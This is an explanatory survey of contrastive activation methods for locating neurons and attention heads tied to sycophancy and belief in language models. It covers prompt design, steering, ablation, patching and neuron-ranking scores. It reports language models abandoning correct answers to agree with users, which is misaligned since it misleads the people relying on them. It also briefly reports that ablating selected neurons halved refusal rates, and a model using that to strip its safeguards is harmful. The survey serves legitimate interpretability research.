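# Contrastive activation methods for finding neurons that encode sycophancy and belief in language models

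## What a neuron is, and what sycophancy and belief mean here

Researchers use contrastive activation methods to find the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. They write two groups of prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on both, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and look for the places where the two groups differ most. Researchers have used this approach to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user.

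A language model might correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra when the user offers no opinion, but answer Sydney when the user insists on Sydney. In that case, the user's remark changed the computation somewhere between the prompt and the answer. Finding where requires some knowledge of how the computation works.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every token position keeps one running list, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer i as

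rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block that holds the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit makes a token more likely.

Attention heads move information between token positions. In the example, the word "Sydney" appears in the user's message, but the model forms its answer at the last token, so the user's opinion has to reach that token to affect the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that write the user's opinion into the last token's residual stream several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

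The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the residual stream into a longer list of hidden units, then compresses that list back to the original length in a step called the down-projection. A neuron is one of those hidden units, read just before the down-projection, and its activation on a given input is a single number. The down-projection has one column of numbers for each neuron, fixed by training. A neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream is its activation multiplied by its column, so an activation of 3 adds three times the column and an activation of -1 subtracts it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how much of this fixed vector is added.

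Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives an example. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little in common.

It matters whether one reads neurons before or after the MLP's down-projection. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour, on a test of subject-verb agreement. Circuits made of activations from before the down-projection were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output. Their explanation is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages training to put meaningful quantities in single units. No comparable pressure applies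 to the individual coordinates of the output.

### When agreement is sycophancy

Early definitions of sycophancy were broad. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) applied the word to any case where a model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways", including flattery and false answers. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also covers praise and emotional validation, but only where affirming the user compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction, so warmth and genuine agreement alone do not count. Chen and colleagues separate sycophantic praise from agreement and study only sycophantic agreement, the form shown in the Sydney example.

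*THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition for a search inside the model. It defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief, so agreement alone is not enough. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia whether or not the user mentions Sydney, it is wrong but not sycophantic. Telling such an error from sycophancy requires running the question both with and without the user's remark.

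Hassani and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the belief push. For each version of the prompt they take the logit of the answer that agrees with the user and subtract the logit of the answer that does not. Call this margin s. Then

belief push = s(belief stated) − s(belief removed)

If a model prefers Canberra by 4 logits without the remark (s = −4) and Sydney by 1 logit with it (s = +1), the push is 5. A model that prefers Sydney by 1 logit in both versions has a push of zero, even though its answer matches the user's opinion both times. A model that moves from −4 to −1 has a push of 3 but still answers Canberra. The push can therefore show the opinion's influence even when the answer stays the same, which a count of wrong answers would miss.

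When a model agrees with a user, it may be sycophantic or it may already favor that view, and testing the opposite view helps distinguish the two. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, presented both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each time as the user's own opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the reverse claim at a comparable rate, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats against dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took. Seven of the 25 topics followed this pattern, with average agreement of 93%. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, which probably raised that figure.

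The same caution applies to headline rates. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models four-choice exam questions preceded by a user's wrong answer. The models picked that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The effect is large, but the rate overstates how many answers the user's opinion changed, because a model guessing at random would pick the user's option a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only questions that the model gets right on its own and wrong after the user's remark. This gives them clean cases for studying the mechanism but doesn't measure how common such cases are.

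*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) extends the rule to longer conversations, where a reply is not sycophantic if the assistant keeps its earlier position when the user pushes back.

If sycophancy is defined by its cause, a model that would have named Sydney as Australia's capital but says Canberra because the user did is sycophantic, even though Canberra is correct. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which defines sycophancy as a tendency to change a factual answer in response to the user's opinion, does not rule this case out. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoid it by using only incorrect user opinions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points to training on human preferences as a source of the tendency, since this training can reward agreement itself if raters favour replies that match their premises.

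### Three things called belief

The word "belief" has three uses in this literature, and a search for one can easily return another.

The first is the stated belief, the text in the prompt where the user claims to believe something. Whether the user is sincere makes no difference to the experiment.

Belief here means what the model itself treats as true. Researchers look for it in an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones, because the model's words are a poor guide to it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters such as Aristotle, who would deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompting, worked examples and ordinary fine-tuning all changed what the models said but had little effect on the internal signal. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour spreads into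 a general change of character, shifted the signal broadly. So when a model tells the user "Sydney", its answer doesn't show whether it still carries a signal for Canberra.

The third use refers to what the model represents someone else as believing. Suppose the user writes that their sister, Mia, thinks the capital is Sydney, and asks what Mia would say. "Sydney" is the correct answer, so giving it is not sycophantic. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses very short prompts of this kind, such as one in which Anna believes the cup is blue when it is another colour. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories. In one, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, many attention heads carried enough information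 to tell what was really in the pitcher. Most heads did no better than chance on what Noor thought was in it, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The model therefore represents the facts and a character's beliefs at least partly separately.

Components that track a character's false belief may not be specific to belief. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, measured how much each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct affected the answer when a character's belief was out of date. They repeated the measurement with an outdated photograph and with a copied Python list that keeps its old values after the original changes. The heads' effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.90 with their effects in the code task. A contrast between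 true and false beliefs can therefore pick out components that process outdated information in general, and a researcher who tested only stories about people could not tell the difference.

"I believe the answer is Sydney" also combines the senses, since it is both a stated belief and information about what a particular person thinks. Wang and colleagues found that sycophancy varied with whose belief it was. Replacing "I believe" with "They believe" reduced sycophancy across their models, although the suggested answer was the same.

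### Reading activations and changing them

A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations, and the usual recipe for one is a subtraction. Run the model on many questions like the Sydney one, average the activations at some layer, do the same for the matching prompts without the remark, and take the difference:

d = mean(activations with the remark) − mean(activations without it)

If everything else cancels out, d points from "no opinion" towards "the user has an opinion". Holding the prompt fixed and varying the answer gives a different direction. The idea that each concept has its own direction is a working assumption. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample, a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending only on how strongly it is added.

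A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe could learn to detect from the last token's activations whether the user had named a wrong capital. High accuracy means the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

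A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network, trained separately from the language model, that approximates an activation using a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might activate whenever a user insists on something. The approximation is never exact, and Arora and colleagues cite this error as one reason to prefer the model's own neurons.

The remaining tools intervene on the model while it runs.

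*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations or subtracts it from them. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) restates the usual convention that a positive multiplier makes the model more sycophantic and a negative one makes it less so. If d captures sycophancy, subtracting it while the model reads the Sydney prompt should make the model answer "Canberra" again.

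*Ablation* switches a component off, either by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset. Using the average disrupts the model less, since a zero can put it in a state that ordinary text never produces. If ablating a neuron changes the model's answer from Sydney back to Canberra, the neuron was helping to produce the answer Sydney. One should also check that the model still answers ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues did this for the heads that carry the user's opinion. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with little loss of accuracy on questions with no opinion attached.

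*Patching* copies a component's activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher can save one head's output from the run without the remark and insert it into the run where the user insists on Sydney. Chen and colleagues score the outcome from 0, where the patch changes nothing, to 1, where it fully restores the original preference for the right answer. Hassani and colleagues patch in both directions. They remove the opinion signal from the run that has it to test whether the component is necessary for the shift, and insert the signal into the run that lacks it to test whether the component is sufficient.

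### From activation addition back to neurons

Most of these tools were developed in 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced activation addition, which subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, rescales the difference and adds it to the model's activations during a new run. Zou and colleagues (2023) proposed representation engineering, a set of techniques for finding concepts such as honesty and emotion in a model's activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) then replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs, so that the quirks of any one prompt would average out. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters.

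Sycophancy was one of the seven behaviours tested. Llama 2 7B's response to a question about eating only dessert at every meal described this as a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet when it was subtracted. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions. In the 13B model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so adding the vector slightly reduced sycophancy. Steering changed sycophancy less than any other behaviour in that test.

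All of this work treated a layer's activations as one long vector. Shone and Dunlap list three reasons why few researchers looked at single neurons: one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders became the standard way around these problems.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora and colleagues showed in January that neurons could give circuits as small as those built from SAE features. In May Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, applied the contrastive subtraction to each MLP neuron separately. Essays and experiments from the interpretability company Goodfire followed in the autumn. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic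 evidence that neurons mix several functions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model have a single function or one that clearly dominates. Researchers still dispute how far that holds. By then O'Brien and colleagues, whose work Hassani and colleagues summarise, had already studied sycophancy at the level of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders and probes to pick out roughly 3% of a model's MLP neurons, retrained only those, and matched the effect of much broader retraining with less data.

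## Building the two sides of a contrast

A contrast subtracts the activations on one side from those on the other, so any consistent difference between the two sides ends up in the result, including differences the researcher didn't intend. Two searches for sycophancy in the same model can return different neurons just because they used different contrasts.

### The usual source of questions

Many of these searches start from a collection of test questions that Perez and colleagues had language models write in 2022. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a user in these questions gives some personal background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The questions cover politics, philosophy and research on natural language processing.

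Panickssery and colleagues print one of the items they used to build their sycophancy vector. The user, Harjit, is a Sikh committed to selfless service and equality, and he asks which of two choices the assistant agrees with more. Choice A is that living by the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, is essential for spiritual fulfilment. Choice B is that Sikh teachings are a noble path but not the only one. A is the sycophantic answer because it matches Harjit's beliefs.

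### One question in four forms

Hassani and colleagues took 8,234 items from this collection and wrote a twin for each, removing the user's belief and keeping the question. They then combined both prompts with both answers. For Harjit's question the four forms look roughly like this:

| | Belief stated | Belief removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees | Harjit's introduction and question, then (A) | The question alone, then (A) |
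| Answer disagrees | Harjit's introduction and question, then (B) | The question alone, then (B) |

Subtracting the lower left cell from the upper left gives a completion contrast, the design used in contrastive activation addition. Averaged over N items, it is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(prompt, agreeing letter) − a(prompt, disagreeing letter)]

where a is the residual stream at the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 items for sycophancy. Harjit's belief is in both prompts, so it cancels. What remains is the difference between having just given the agreeing answer and having just given the other one.

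The researcher supplied both answers, so the model chose neither. To test whether the letter still had an effect, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after it. After (A) the model defended the choice, and after (B) it wrote that many paths can lead to fulfilment, which suggests that the letter commits the model to a position. But after (A) it also wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree", as if it were Harjit, and after (B) it told the user that "the choice you have made is a valid one", as if Harjit had picked B. The subtraction may therefore also pick up some confusion over who is speaking.

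A condition contrast subtracts across a row instead:

d = (1/N) Σ [h(belief stated, answer) − h(belief removed, same answer)]

where h is the activation of one component, such as an attention head, at the token where the model gives its answer. Now the answer cancels, and d captures what changes inside the model when Harjit's belief enters the prompt. Hassani and colleagues prefer this design because a completion contrast can mix sycophancy with the representation of the answer itself.

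This contrast can pick out neurons that have no influence on the answer. Harjit's introduction describes a person, a religion and a set of values, and a neuron that responds to any of these will have different activations in the two columns. Hassani and colleagues therefore also swapped activations between the twins to see which components changed the answer.

The right-hand column allows one more check. Subtracting its lower cell from its upper cell gives the direction that separates the two answers when there is no user to agree with. If this direction is nearly the same as the completion contrast, the completion contrast mostly captures the difference between the answers rather than agreement with the user.

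### Belief push in numbers

The belief push is the change in the margin between the agreeing and the disagreeing answer when the belief is added. It uses the same twins but leaves the answer open, and Hassani and colleagues average it over many items. Suppose that Harjit's introduction moves the margin from −1 to +3, while the beliefs in a second and a third item move it from −4 to −1 and from +0.5 to −0.5. The three pushes are 4, 3 and −1, with a mean of 2 logits. Despite this average shift, the rate of agreement stays at one item in three, because the model picks the agreeing answer only on the first item with the belief stated and only on the third without it.

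Hassani and colleagues also report the change in the rate, which they call "nudge shift", and track how often the model picks the agreeing answer when no belief is present. Without this second measure, an edit that made the model equally likely to pick any answer would look successful, because it would also bring the push to zero. If the push turns negative after an edit, the edit has overshot, and the user's belief now makes the model less likely to pick the user's answer.

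### Persona vectors: telling the model how to behave

An instruction contrast compares a model told to show a trait with the same model told not to. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this method in 2025 and called the results persona vectors.

The researcher describes the trait, and a language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one to elicit the trait and one to elicit its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues wrote such a pair for a separate experiment: "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good" and "You think for yourself and are always truthful". The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait and how coherent it is, and the researcher discards the answers that fail. The persona vector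 is the mean activation over the remaining answers given under the trait prompts, minus the mean over those given under the opposite prompts.

Studies differ in how they prompt for answers and filter them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) combines five phrasings of the instruction with 20 questions, for 100 answers per persona. Because it uses base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, its prompts describe a character called Alex and ask what Alex would do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies the method to sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 400 answers, keeping those from positive prompts that score above 50 and those from negative prompts that score below 50. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, keeping a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart.

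Where the researcher reads the activations also matters. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes each vector separately from the average over the prompt, the average over the answer, and the last prompt token. At the last prompt token, the model hasn't written anything yet, so any difference must come from the instruction. A difference between answer averages can also come from what the two answers say.

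Instruction contrasts let the model answer in free text instead of forcing it to pick a letter, but they control for fewer other differences between the two sides. A model told to be agreeable may also write longer or warmer responses, and the vector will include those differences too. The contrast also measures how the model follows a request for flattery, which may not use the same components as flattery that nobody asked for.

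The answers may also cover only part of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked the sycophantic answers used to build their vectors for emotional validation, indirectness and unchallenged premises. Emotional validation was rare at every stage of training, which they partly attributed to the extraction prompts.

The negative side of a contrast can be the model's default behavior instead of the opposite trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) uses existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, each computed by subtracting the model's activations as its default assistant from its activations in that role. The vectors for three selected critical roles reduced sycophancy in two models, although they were not built for that purpose. On average, they achieved 68% of the effect of a completion-contrast vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors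 were nearly perpendicular to the completion-contrast vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. In Qwen, random vectors of the same size also lowered sycophancy on average, so part of the 98% may come from perturbing the model in any direction.

### Changing the opinion, its source or the outcome

A researcher can also include a user opinion on both sides of the contrast and vary whether it is correct. For example, the user says the capital of Australia is Sydney in one prompt and Canberra in the other. The prompts match in format and length, and subtracting one side's activations from the other's cancels the effect of an opinion being present. The remaining difference reflects both the opinion's falsehood and its conflict with the model's own answer.

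A model that agrees with both users gives a false answer to one and a true answer to the other, so sycophancy and falsehood vary together. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks attention heads separately for sycophancy and for factual lying, using datasets that share no content. Across twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were on both lists. A head that stands out in a contrast of wrong and correct opinions may therefore handle false answers in general.

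*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) is designed to separate deference to the user from a tendency to absorb any new claim in the prompt. Hassani and colleagues' condition contrast can't do this, because they remove a belief by deleting both the claim and the person making it. The 2026 study keeps the wrong claim and attributes it either to the user or to someone else. In a second test, the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. A third test varies who will see the model's reply, because a model that agrees only to please its user should answer differently when the user won't see the reply.

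Other studies sort the examples by how the model responds. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a user responds to the model's first answer with polite doubt, such as "are you sure?". The model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 21% of cases, which form the sycophantic side, and kept a correct answer in 31%. The model generates these answers itself, with no forced letters, but the researcher no longer controls what differs between the sides. A model probably switches more often on questions where it was already unsure, so the contrast may pick up uncertainty.

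### Controlling the other differences

The answer letter is the easiest confound to treat exactly. Let s be the part of the difference due to agreement, and L the difference between the letters A and B. An item whose agreeing answer is A contributes s + L, and an item whose agreeing answer is B contributes s − L. If a fraction f of the items have A as the agreeing answer, the average is

v = s + (2f − 1)L

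Suppose the agreeing answer is at A in a fraction f of the items, and L is the difference in activations between answering A and answering B. At f = 0.7, the contrast vector contains 0.4L. At f = 0.5, the letter's effect cancels, provided that the effects of letter and agreement add. Yang and colleagues sampled 450 items with the agreeing answer at A in half of them, and Hassani and colleagues used 4,117 items with it at A and 4,117 with it at B.

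Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by answer letter, but begin to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers. Balancing the letters also matters when measuring sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues found a 93% bias towards option A in Gemma 2 27B, which would make the model look highly sycophantic on any test where A was usually the agreeing answer. They showed each of their 300 questions with the options in both orders.

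Balancing the answer letters does not control for what the forced answer says. The answer that agrees with Harjit, for example, is also the devout one. If most users in the set were religious, a completion contrast would partly reflect religion. Including users with opposite views on the same question would help, and the condition contrast avoids the problem by holding the answer fixed.

Length is hard to match, particularly in a condition contrast, because a prompt with a biography is longer than one without. Replacing the biography with a neutral passage of equal length would give a closer match than deleting it. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn controlled for length in multi-turn conversations. They first had GPT-5-mini cut each reply down to the part that showed whether the model gave in. They then trimmed the dataset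 until sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations had the same average number of tokens, which left 500 of each. They also controlled for topic, the number of turns, the phrasing of the user's pushback and the point at which the reply ended. They expect that some irrelevant differences remain, and suspect them in the Llama data on factual claims, where steering had a weaker and less regular effect.

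If the two sides of a contrast differ in topic, that difference can swamp all others. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) runs 948 social situations under three sycophantic system prompts and a neutral one. Activations for the same situation under two different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which the paper attributes to the shared situation. But activations for two different situations under the same prompt were about as similar, so the shared situation can't be the whole explanation, and most of each activation must be common to all the runs. The sycophantic prompt's effect is tiny by comparison, and subtracting the neutral run's activation for the same situation removes most of what obscures it.

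Researchers also need to take care when splitting data that contains matched pairs. Hassani and colleagues kept all forms of an item in the same split. Otherwise, the data for testing a direction could contain matched versions of the prompts that produced it.

### Adding a spoken agreement or disagreement

Prompt format can determine how well a vector works. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared three sycophancy vectors on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. They measured sycophancy as the share of multiple-choice exam answers that the model changed after the user challenged them.

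Two of the vectors came from paired replies to the same challenged question, one giving in and the other holding firm. For the first vector, each reply was only an answer letter. For the second, each reply also included a short statement of agreement or disagreement. In one reply, the model tells the user they are right and apologises before giving the new letter. In the other, it disagrees and expresses confidence in its earlier answer before repeating the letter. The third vector, from earlier work by Blank and colleagues, was the model's activations after preference training minus its activations before, on conversations in which the preference-trained model gave in.

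The vector with the spoken statement steered best. Depending on its sign and strength, the model changed its answer after 0% to 90% of challenges. A random direction lowered the rate only to 43%. Replies were also most coherent with this vector. Fel and colleagues tested each vector at the layer where it had the largest effect, so an unlucky choice of layer does not explain the result.

A likely reason is that a lone letter gives the model little else to represent. A sentence such as "I apologize for the mistake" spreads the act of giving in over several tokens, but it also adds the wording of an apology, and there is evidence that the vector picked up this wording. Fel and colleagues had a language model label the tokens to which each vector responded most strongly, without telling it what the vectors were for. Labels about stance or agreement appeared only for the vector with the spoken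 statement, and only in its first eight layers, where it responded to the opening words of its training replies. The other labels described sentence boundaries, stock phrases and formatting. The vector is good for changing behaviour in this test, but a neuron that contributes to it could encode a phrase such as "You're right" rather than the act of giving in.

For later measurements, Fel and colleagues varied the wording across five templates for each side and averaged activations only over the tokens before the answer letter, so that the letter could not affect the average. In one training run, they sorted 4,706 conversations by whether the model had actually given in, instead of using scripted replies.

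### What opinion questions leave out

Harjit's question has no correct answer, so the model can agree with Harjit without saying anything false. In a contrast built from such questions, the user's view never conflicts with what the model treats as true. The contrast may therefore capture courtesy towards a believer as much as a willingness to abandon a fact.

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, at each stage of its training and found that different measures of sycophancy moved in opposite directions. Between the base model and the final version, agreement on the Perez questions rose from 71.4% to 91.7%, while the rate at which the model gave up a correct mathematical or medical answer after a rebuttal fell from 65.9% to 42.6%. On a third test, which scores personal advice for excessive validation and similar faults, sycophancy rose from 41.2% to 74.5%. A direction drawn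 from the Perez questions could track the first change and miss the second. Yang and colleagues obtained nearly parallel directions from two separate samples, but sampling more questions of the same type would not reveal this problem.

The items also consist of a single turn, so they include no earlier answer from the model. Chen and colleagues compared the attention heads involved when a user names an answer with those involved when a user only expresses doubt about the model's reply. The heads' effects in the two settings correlated at only 0.27. Several of the heads active under doubt strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A search based on Harjit's question is unlikely to find such heads, because it has no earlier answer for them to suppress.

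## From activation differences to a ranked list of neurons

Once the two sides of a contrast are ready, every neuron in the model has an average activation on each side. To get a short list from hundreds of thousands of these averages, researchers need a score to rank the neurons, and different scores put different neurons at the top. They also need a cut-off to decide how many neurons to keep.

### Contrastive neuron attribution

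The simplest score is the difference itself. Herring and colleagues call their version contrastive neuron attribution. For sycophancy, it would work like this:

1. Write factual questions with a wrong opinion from the user ("What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney") for the positive side, and the same questions without the opinion for the negative side.
2. Run every prompt through the model and record each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt.
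3. Average each neuron's activations over each side and subtract.
4. Exclude neurons that fire on nearly everything. To find them, run a varied set of prompts and flag any neuron that is among the 0.1% most active on at least 80% of them.
5. Rank the remaining neurons by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and keep the top 0.1%.

For neuron j, with positive prompts P⁺ and negative prompts P⁻, the third step is

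δⱼ = (1/|P⁺|) Σ aⱼ(x) over x in P⁺ − (1/|P⁻|) Σ aⱼ(x) over x in P⁻

where aⱼ(x) is the neuron's activation on prompt x. All layers compete in one ranking. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, so the top 0.1% is about 459 neurons.

The method takes little compute because it needs no gradients and no additional network. With 100 prompts on each side, the main comparison takes 200 forward passes. In a completion contrast, both sides share the same prompt, so every difference at the last prompt token is exactly zero, and researchers have to measure activations at the answer instead.

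Herring and colleagues tested the method's effect on behaviour only for refusal. Switching off the selected neurons more than halved the refusal rate in six of eight chat models. They left open whether the method works for other behaviours, and *Model Neuroscience*, an article from their employer, Nous Research, still lists more behaviours as future work. Other groups have since ranked neurons for sycophancy, but used scores that also estimate each neuron's effect on the answer.

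### A worked example

Suppose a researcher records the activations of four neurons on four questions, each asked with and without the user's opinion. The numbers are invented, and "spread" is the standard deviation within each condition.

| Neuron | Opinion stated | Opinion removed | Difference | Spread | Difference ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
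| B | 8, 2, 8, 2 | 0, 6, 0, 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 33, 27, 33, 27 | 24, 30, 30, 24 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.7, −0.1, 0.7, −0.1 | 1.1, 1.9, 1.9, 1.1 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −3.0 |

Neuron C ranks first by difference, but the filter removes it because it is highly active on every prompt. A two-neuron list therefore contains B and D. It excludes A, even though the opinion raised A's activation on all four questions. The opinion raised B's activation by 8 on two questions and lowered it by 4 on the other two, so B outranks A only because its activations are large.

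Dividing by the spread puts A first and D second, and moves B to the bottom. It would also have lowered C's rank without any filter. Neurons like C occur in real models. Arora and colleagues removed 12 by hand from their circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because those neurons appeared in every dataset.

The AUROC also rewards consistency. It is the probability that a neuron's value is higher on a randomly chosen positive example than on a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 means the neuron does not separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly. Neuron A scores 1, D scores 0 and B scores 0.75. Arora and colleagues applied this measure to neurons' estimated effects in addition problems. For every possible last digit of the sum, they found a neuron scoring at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

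Dividing by the spread can give a high score to a neuron that adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A neuron with a difference of 0.01 and a spread of 0.001 would score 10, twice as much as A. Small prompt sets make misleading scores more common, and Herring and colleagues used only eight prompts a side for some of their tasks. At that size, if activations were independent, normally distributed and unrelated to the contrast, about 459 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would differ by more than twice their spread by chance. With 100 prompts a side, the cutoff that the same number would pass by chance drops to about half their spread. When the prompts come in matched pairs, using the spread of the differences within pairs also helps, because it removes variation between questions.

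### Adding the effect on the answer

Because a neuron can respond to the user's opinion without affecting the answer, Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, multiply the change in activation by a second number:

importance = c × Δa

Here Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts. The coupling c is how far one unit of activation moves the margin between two answers, and it is computed directly from the model's weights.

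Suppose A and D have couplings of 0.5 and 0.4, both towards Sydney. The opinion raises A by 1.0, which adds 0.5 logits in favour of Sydney, and lowers D by 1.2, which subtracts 0.48. Contrastive neuron attribution would treat both as sycophancy neurons, but returning both to their no-opinion values would move the margin by only 0.02. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they chose neurons by the size of Δa alone. Ablating 50 neurons had less effect than ablating 10, because some of the additional neurons had the opposite effect.

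For sycophancy, they compared prompts containing a false premise with prompts containing a true one and measured the model's preference for "No" over "Yes". Their top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B were between layers 20 and 35 of the model's 36 layers. Ablating these neurons reduced the preference for "No" by 80%. In this test, the neurons helped the model reject the false premise, so a neuron on a "sycophancy" list may work against sycophancy.

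The same score also picked out neurons for factual recall, arithmetic and code, but ablating those changed nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the neurons responding strongly but being only weakly coupled to the output. However, their score already includes this coupling, so high-scoring neurons still need a causal test.

This score takes two forward passes per prompt, about the same as a plain difference. But c counts only a neuron's direct path to the output, so the score underestimates middle-layer neurons that act through later layers.

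Gradients take those indirect paths into account. A gradient estimates how much the answer margin would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used, computes

RelP(v) = Δv × ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the change in neuron v between the two prompts and m is the margin, for example the logit of Sydney minus the logit of Canberra. To make the gradient more reliable, RelP treats several nonlinear steps as constants, including the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. One backward pass scores every neuron, while an older method, integrated gradients, took ten in their setup. However, if a neuron promotes sycophancy by making later heads attend more to the user's remark, RelP gives it no credit for that, because it holds the attention patterns fixed.

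Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, applied a similar gradient score to sycophancy. To rank neurons for giving in, they compared a model's activations with no follow-up message to its activations after the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" They made a second ranking for cases where the model corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence. On questions about common misconceptions, the two rankings shared between 32 and 45 of their top 50 neurons, depending on the model. Both rankings subtract a run with no follow-up message, so part of the overlap may come from neurons that respond to any follow-up.

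The choice of score also matters more for neurons further down the list. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared neuron rankings for a grammar task in Pythia-1b, a small open model. RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. Two versions of RelP, which differ in how they treat effects passing through later MLPs, agreed on 42 of the top 50 but only 356 of the top 1,024. If the same holds for sycophancy, the choice of method would have little effect on the first few dozen neurons in a list of 459 but would change many of the rest.

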